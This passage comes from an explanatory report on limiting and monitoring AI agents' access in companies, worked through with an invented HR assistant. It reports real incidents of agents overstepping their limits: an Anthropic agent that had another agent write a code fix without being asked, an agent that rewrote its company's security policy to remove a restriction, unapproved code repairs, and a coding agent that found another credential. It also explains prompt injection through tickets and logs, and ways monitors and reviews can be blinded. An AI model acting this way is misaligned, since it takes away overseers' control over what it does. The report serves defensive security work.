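Kern and colleagues explain why reviewers who are unsure tend to approve. Someone presumably had a reason to grant the permission. If the reviewer wrongly removes it, an employee can't work and complains the same day, whereas a wrong approval usually has no visible effect. Anyone reviewing the assistant's permissions would face the same pressure, because 300 employees would notice if the assistant stopped answering their questions. The company can reduce that pressure by first removing the permission in a test environment and running typical tasks there.

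Several of these researchers worked for Nexis, which sells software for access reviews, and the 2024 experiment used its product. Their finding that reviews miss a lot of excess access supports the case for better tools. None of the studies tested reviews of AI agents' permissions. Agents might be easier to review because there are fewer of them than employees, or harder because fewer people understand what they do. Groll's software would have little data to learn from at a company with a few agents that all do different jobs.

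### How long does an excess permission last?

The effect of missed permissions on delay is easy to calculate. Suppose the company reviews the assistant every 90 days, and an excess permission is equally likely to arise on any day between two reviews. It then waits 45 days on average for the first review. If each review catches it with probability p, reviewers miss it (1 − p)/p times on average before they find it, and each miss adds another 90 days:

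average duration = 45 + 90 × (1 − p)/p days

The same calculation for monthly reviews replaces 90 with 30 and 45 with 15:

| Chance that a review catches it | Reviews every 90 days | Reviews every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 days | 15 days |
| 75% | 75 days | 25 days |
| 50% | 135 days | 45 days |
| 25% | 315 days | 105 days |
| 5.4% | about 1,600 days | about 540 days |

The second row is close to what Baumer's participants achieved under good conditions. The last row uses the rough estimate for the European company. If that estimate is right, an excess permission would last more than four years despite quarterly reviews.

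More frequent reviews help only if reviewers stay careful. Switching from quarterly to monthly reviews triples the work, and tired reviewers may start approving everything. Quarterly reviews that each catch 75% of excess permissions remove them after 75 days on average, while monthly reviews that each catch 25% take 105 days.

The formula assumes that each review is independent of the earlier ones. But a reviewer who thought the assistant needed pay data in March will probably think so again in June, so real delays may be longer. A different reviewer, or new information such as a log of what the assistant has used, would make the second review more independent of the first. The time an administrator takes to remove the access also adds to the delay.

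Reviewing permissions after each change can shorten the delay. Suppose someone grants the assistant an unnecessary permission and a reviewer checks the change one day later, with a 50% chance of catching the mistake. If the reviewer misses it, the quarterly reviews still apply. The average time the permission stays in place falls from 135 days to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 135 = 68 days. These reviews don't help with a permission that was once necessary and no longer is, because no change is recorded when the work stops.

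### Are scheduled reviews too slow for agents?

NHI Mgmt Group's *Why do AI agents complicate traditional access reviews?* argues that an agent can gain permissions across many systems and finish its work before the next review begins. It recommends credentials that expire with each task and checks on every request. In SC Media, Michelle Drolet, founder of the security firm Towerwall, similarly argues that security teams should move from periodic checks to continuous monitoring. NHI Mgmt Group's only figure, SailPoint's 80% for unintended actions, doesn't measure how well reviews work.

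An access review can't stop an agent in the middle of a task. Even a weekly review would come too late to stop an assistant that can read every disciplinary file in about half an hour.

But someone still has to review the decisions behind the faster controls. Even if the assistant gets a new credential for each task, the company sets an upper limit on what those credentials can include, and that limit can become too broad, just as a standing permission can. NHI Mgmt Group itself recommends reviewing the access policy again when an agent's tools, prompts or objectives change. Alerts from continuous monitoring are of little use unless someone is responsible for the agent and can say whether its behaviour is normal. AWS similarly warns, about its own weekly checks, that automation alone produces findings that no one acts on.

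A review can also find access that monitoring would overlook. If the leave assistant started opening disciplinary letters during its learning period, doing so is part of the baseline and won't raise an alert, but a reviewer can ask why it needs them. An abandoned pilot's credential may go unused for a year and raise no alert until another agent finds it. If nobody claims the credential during a review, an administrator can disable it the same day.

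## Which failures do the three controls catch together?

Each of the three controls depends on information from the others, so a mistake in one can spread to the rest. At an access review, for example, the assistant's owner can remove its access to pay data only if the HR system has a separate permission for pay. She can see whether the assistant has used that permission only if there is a log of its use.

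### How each control supplies the others

Segmentation lets a company choose which first accesses trigger an urgent alert. If the HR system has separate permissions for leave balances, pay data, health notes and disciplinary letters, its log can show which of the four the assistant opened, and the company can set urgent alerts for the last three. If one permission covers the whole system, the assistant's first question about leave triggers the only alert, and opening health notes later triggers none.

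Alerts in turn show the reviewer how the agent uses its permissions. Suppose the assistant still has access to pay data, and in March it opens Dana's pay record because she asks what a week of unpaid leave would cost her. An analyst looks into the alert, finds the question reasonable and writes down why. In April, the reviewer can see that the assistant used the permission once in 90 days, and for what reason. Without the analyst's note, she would see only that the permission had been used, and would probably let the assistant keep it.

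The reviewer can then narrow the assistant's access, for example by asking the HR team for a tool that returns only the cost of a week's unpaid leave for the person who asks. With that tool, the assistant no longer needs pay data, and the company can remove the permission. This also improves the alerts. After the March question, pay data was part of the assistant's baseline, so a second read would not have triggered an alert. Now the HR system refuses every such request and can report each refusal. OpenAI recommends that operators be able to see which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The next reviewer needs the same information.

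### How one wrong label can disable all three

Suppose HR adds a "reason for absence" field to the leave table. The field often contains a diagnosis, but someone labels it "internal", like the leave balance. The assistant's permission covers internal leave data, so the HR system lets the assistant read the field. This doesn't trigger an urgent alert, because the field isn't on the list of sensitive data. At the next review, the owner sees a permission for internal leave data that the assistant uses all day, and she keeps it.

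A company that counts on three layers of protection should allow for such shared mistakes. Suppose each control misses 20% of the failures it should catch. If the misses were independent, all three controls would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if a share q of failures involves wrongly labelled data, and all three controls rely on the labels, the share that gets past them is:

missed by all three = q + (1 − q) × 0.2³

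If q is 5%, the result is about 5.8%, seven times as high. These numbers are invented, but the result can never fall below q, however good the alerts and reviews are otherwise. A reviewer can find some of the wrong labels by checking the content of a sample of the records the assistant read last month.

Logs that don't distinguish an agent from its user cause a similar problem. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that most default logs have this flaw. CrowdStrike sells software to address it. If the assistant opens health notes under Ruth's name, it triggers no alert because she opens them regularly, and whoever reviews her access sees a permission she seems to need.

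The damage can also start with the alerts. An analyst with too many alerts may dismiss one about disciplinary letters without checking it. Access to the letters then becomes part of the baseline, and by the next review the log may show regular use of the permission.

### Five failures at the invented company

The table shows how the three controls handle five failures. Its alerts follow the basic rule, which compares each access only with the history of the account that made it.

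| Failure | Data segmentation | First-access alert | Access review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads pay records for the first time | Prevents it if the assistant has no permission for pay data | Detects it, but only after the first read unless the system holds the request | Prevents it if an earlier review removed the permission |
| The assistant reads every ticket in the support system, which it uses daily | Misses it, because the assistant may read tickets | Misses it, because the system is familiar | Misses it unless the reviewer checks how many tickets the assistant read |
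| A salesperson gets a colleague's leave balance through the assistant | Prevents it if the HR system also checks the salesperson's permissions | Misses it, because the assistant reads leave balances every day | Detects the weakness if the reviewer asks whose permissions the HR system checks |
| The assistant works out a colleague's commission from the sales data and the wiki | Misses it unless the company has put one of the two out of reach | Misses it, because both are familiar | Detects the weakness if the reviewer considers the two permissions together |
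| The assistant asks a second agent for pay data | Prevents it if the HR system checks everyone in the chain | Misses it if the second agent reads pay data regularly | Detects the weakness if the reviewer examines what the agents can ask of each other |

The first read of pay records is the only failure that all three controls could catch. The other failures can happen without either agent opening anything new, so the basic alert misses them.

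Bulk reading is the hardest failure for the three controls to catch, because the assistant needs access to tickets and no reviewer would remove that access. Matt Caulfield, who runs identity products at Cisco, argues in VentureBeat for controlling individual actions as well as access. According to the article, an agent might make 500 calls in three seconds, which no employee would do. If the support system holds 40,000 tickets and each call returns one, at that speed an agent could read them all in four minutes.

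The company could therefore limit each task to 50 tickets. An attacker who planted the same instruction in many tickets could still collect 50 at a time. At 600 questions a day, that would be up to 30,000 tickets a day, so the ticket system also needs a daily limit for the whole account. Both limits would occasionally stop legitimate work, such as a yearly analysis of complaints, and someone would have to approve an exception.

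Requests between agents are hard to reconstruct afterwards. 1Password, which sells credential management software, says one piece of work can appear under a user's name in one system, a service account in another and an access token in a third. If the HR log shows only that the second agent read a pay record, no one who receives an alert or reviews access can connect the read to the assistant.

### How Anthropic's agent got a repair written

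In one real case, Anthropic's incident-response agent made such a request when it asked another agent for a code repair. The agent had taken over much of an on-call engineer's routine work, such as opening a chat channel for the incident, bringing in the right colleagues and documenting everything. Clinton says it had three tools, for reading production logs, posting in Slack and drafting a report.

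Clinton's team assessed the agent by asking what untrusted content it would read, what it could do and on whose behalf, how much harm it could cause, and how much of its activity the team would see. The agent could create messages and documents, but not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. A record of every action went to the company's security monitoring system.

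The team also concluded that the agent read no untrusted content, because the logs and the Slack messages were Anthropic's own. Another company should check this before copying the assessment. Production logs often record part of what outside users send, such as the text of a failed request, and an attacker could hide instructions in that text.

In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause in a stack trace, which lists the functions a program was running when it failed. According to Clinton, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had done what it was asked to do and that the human was absent, then suggested that it could fix the problem. Although nobody had asked it to, it sent a Slack message to an agent that could write code changes and submit them for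 review. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

Segmentation kept the first agent out of the code, but that agent could still reach another agent that could change it. A first-access alert would have helped only if the company had counted each agent in Slack as a separate resource. A scheduled review would have found that the first agent had the same three tools as before.

The switch to a new model might not have prompted a review either, because OpenAI's list of changes that call for one does not mention new models. The agent's new behaviour could count as added autonomy, which is on the list, but the company would have noticed that behaviour only after the request.

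The effective limit was a separate rule requiring a person to review code before it goes live. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential result an agent can produce before another independent decision. For Anthropic's agent, this grew from a chat message to a proposed code change. Clinton says the worst case is now a submitted change that contains a line from the production logs.

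That assessment depends on the reviewer catching a harmful repair. By July 2026, an internal agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. Reviewers with that much to read could start approving changes without much thought, as users do with permission prompts, though Clinton doesn't report that this has happened.

Anthropic decided to keep the behaviour, and requests between the two agents are now a normal part of its incident response. Clinton advises companies to base limits on access and actions rather than on what they believe the current model can do. His case supports this advice, because the agent's use of the tools changed while the assessment of them stayed the same. However, the case is Anthropic's own account of an incident that ended well.

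### A rewritten policy and an unapproved repair

In a keynote on 24 March at RSAC 2026, a large security conference in San Francisco, CrowdStrike's chief executive George Kurtz described two cases that went less smoothly. RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026) advertised the keynote as an account of critical failures with AI agents. VentureBeat (2026) reports that both cases happened at Fortune 50 companies, which are among the largest in the United States, but does not name the companies.

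In one case, a chief executive's agent lacked the permission it needed to fix a problem, so it rewrote the company's security policy to remove the restriction. Nobody had stolen its credential, and every identity check passed. In the other, one of 100 agents working together in Slack found a defect in some code, and another agent fixed it without human approval. VentureBeat reports that both companies found out by accident.

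SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) tells the stories somewhat differently. A company had given an agent the security policy to work with, and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails. The article says the Slack agent "managed to get around every security boundary" but does not mention a code repair.

Both articles rely on Kurtz, whose company sells monitoring for agents, and neither describes financial loss or leaked data. The two cases are therefore weaker evidence than the one from Anthropic, which described its own agent and named the tools and models.

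If the policy case happened as VentureBeat describes it, the agent's list of permissions understated its reach, because an agent that can edit the policy can give itself any access the policy controls. Segmentation could have prevented the change by denying the agent write access to the policy. A reviewer could also have found that access beforehand. VentureBeat advises companies to list every agent that can change security policies, identity settings or firewall rules, and to flag those that can change their own controls.

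A first-access alert would have reported the edit if it was the agent's first, but only after the restriction was gone. VentureBeat compared products from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks in March 2026 and found that none had a ready-made detection for an agent rewriting its own policy. Even without a sophisticated product, a company can raise an alert for every policy change by an agent's account, not just the first, because such changes should be rare.

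The code repair in Slack closely resembles what happened at Anthropic, where one agent also found a fault and another wrote the fix. Anthropic's process required a person to review the change, but at Kurtz's unnamed company nobody approved the fix.

### Why limiting the agent would not have helped Meta

In March 2026, data was exposed at Meta after an employee followed an agent's wrong advice. This case is better documented, because The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* drew on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed that the incident happened.

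OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, attributes the exposure to the agent. Futurism reports Meta's statement that the agent itself changed nothing, which suggests that the employee was responsible instead, but Meta built the agent and has an interest in this version. There may also have been other causes, since the internal report mentioned additional issues without specifying them, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*.

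Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent didn't need privileged access to cause the breach: "It just needed a human to trust its output." Tighter limits on the agent's own access would therefore not have helped.

A quarterly access review would have come far too late, but first-access alerts could have helped if they covered employees as well as agents. Several engineers opening sensitive systems for the first time within the same two hours would be a strong sign that someone had changed a permission by mistake. But the alert would have fired only if engineers opened the data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

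A check before the change took effect could have prevented the exposure. A company can require a second person to approve any change that opens sensitive data to more people, whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. The approver has to know who should see the data and must not rely on the same agent to judge whether the change is safe.

### Controlling where data can go

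The three controls mainly govern what an agent can read. If an agent has a good reason to read pay data, as in Ruth's audit, the company must also control where that data can go. OpenAI warns that a policy that lets an agent analyse customer records is incomplete unless it also limits where those records can go.

Clinton considers a list of approved destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic from the agent's environment goes through a proxy, a program that relays requests only to addresses on the list. The agent must not be able to change the proxy's settings or bypass it. If a hidden instruction makes the agent collect salary data and try to upload it to an attacker's website, the proxy blocks the connection.

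The list doesn't help when the data leaves through an approved destination. The invented company's assistant drafts replies to support tickets, so the ticket system has to be on the list. If a customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction to include salaries in the reply, and the assistant follows it, the proxy lets the reply through because the ticket system is approved. To catch this, a person has to read the reply before it goes out, or the ticket system has to check it for pay data. The list also doesn't stop the assistant from posting a health note in an internal chat channel.

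An agent can also get around its limits by finding another credential, as the coding agent at PocketOS did. Clinton's rule is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold a credential worth stealing. When Claude Cowork runs remotely, a proxy outside that environment adds the real credential to each call to a connected application. The agent can use the connection but cannot copy the credential for use elsewhere. The proxy does not restrict what the agent does through the connection, so the company still has to limit the connection's permissions.

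### Keeping agents away from their own controls

An agent must not be able to change the rules, records or labels that the three controls use. OpenAI says companies should test for tampering with controls and audit records, among other failures. It wants companies to confirm that they can still trace each action to whoever took it and that the controls still work.

This covers more than the security policy. Suppose the example company's security team keeps its list of sensitive systems on a wiki page, and the monitoring software reads the list from there. The company then lets the assistant edit the wiki to correct outdated instructions. The assistant could now also remove the pay system from the list, and its first access to pay data would then raise no urgent alert. It might do so without bad intent, for example because an employee asks it to tidy up old pages.

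A reviewer would probably class the wiki as low-risk unless someone had recorded that the alerts depend on it. The simplest solution is to move the list to a system that no agent can edit, along with the alert rules, the access logs and the record of past reviews. An agent that finds a mistake in any of these can report it to the person responsible, who decides whether to correct it.
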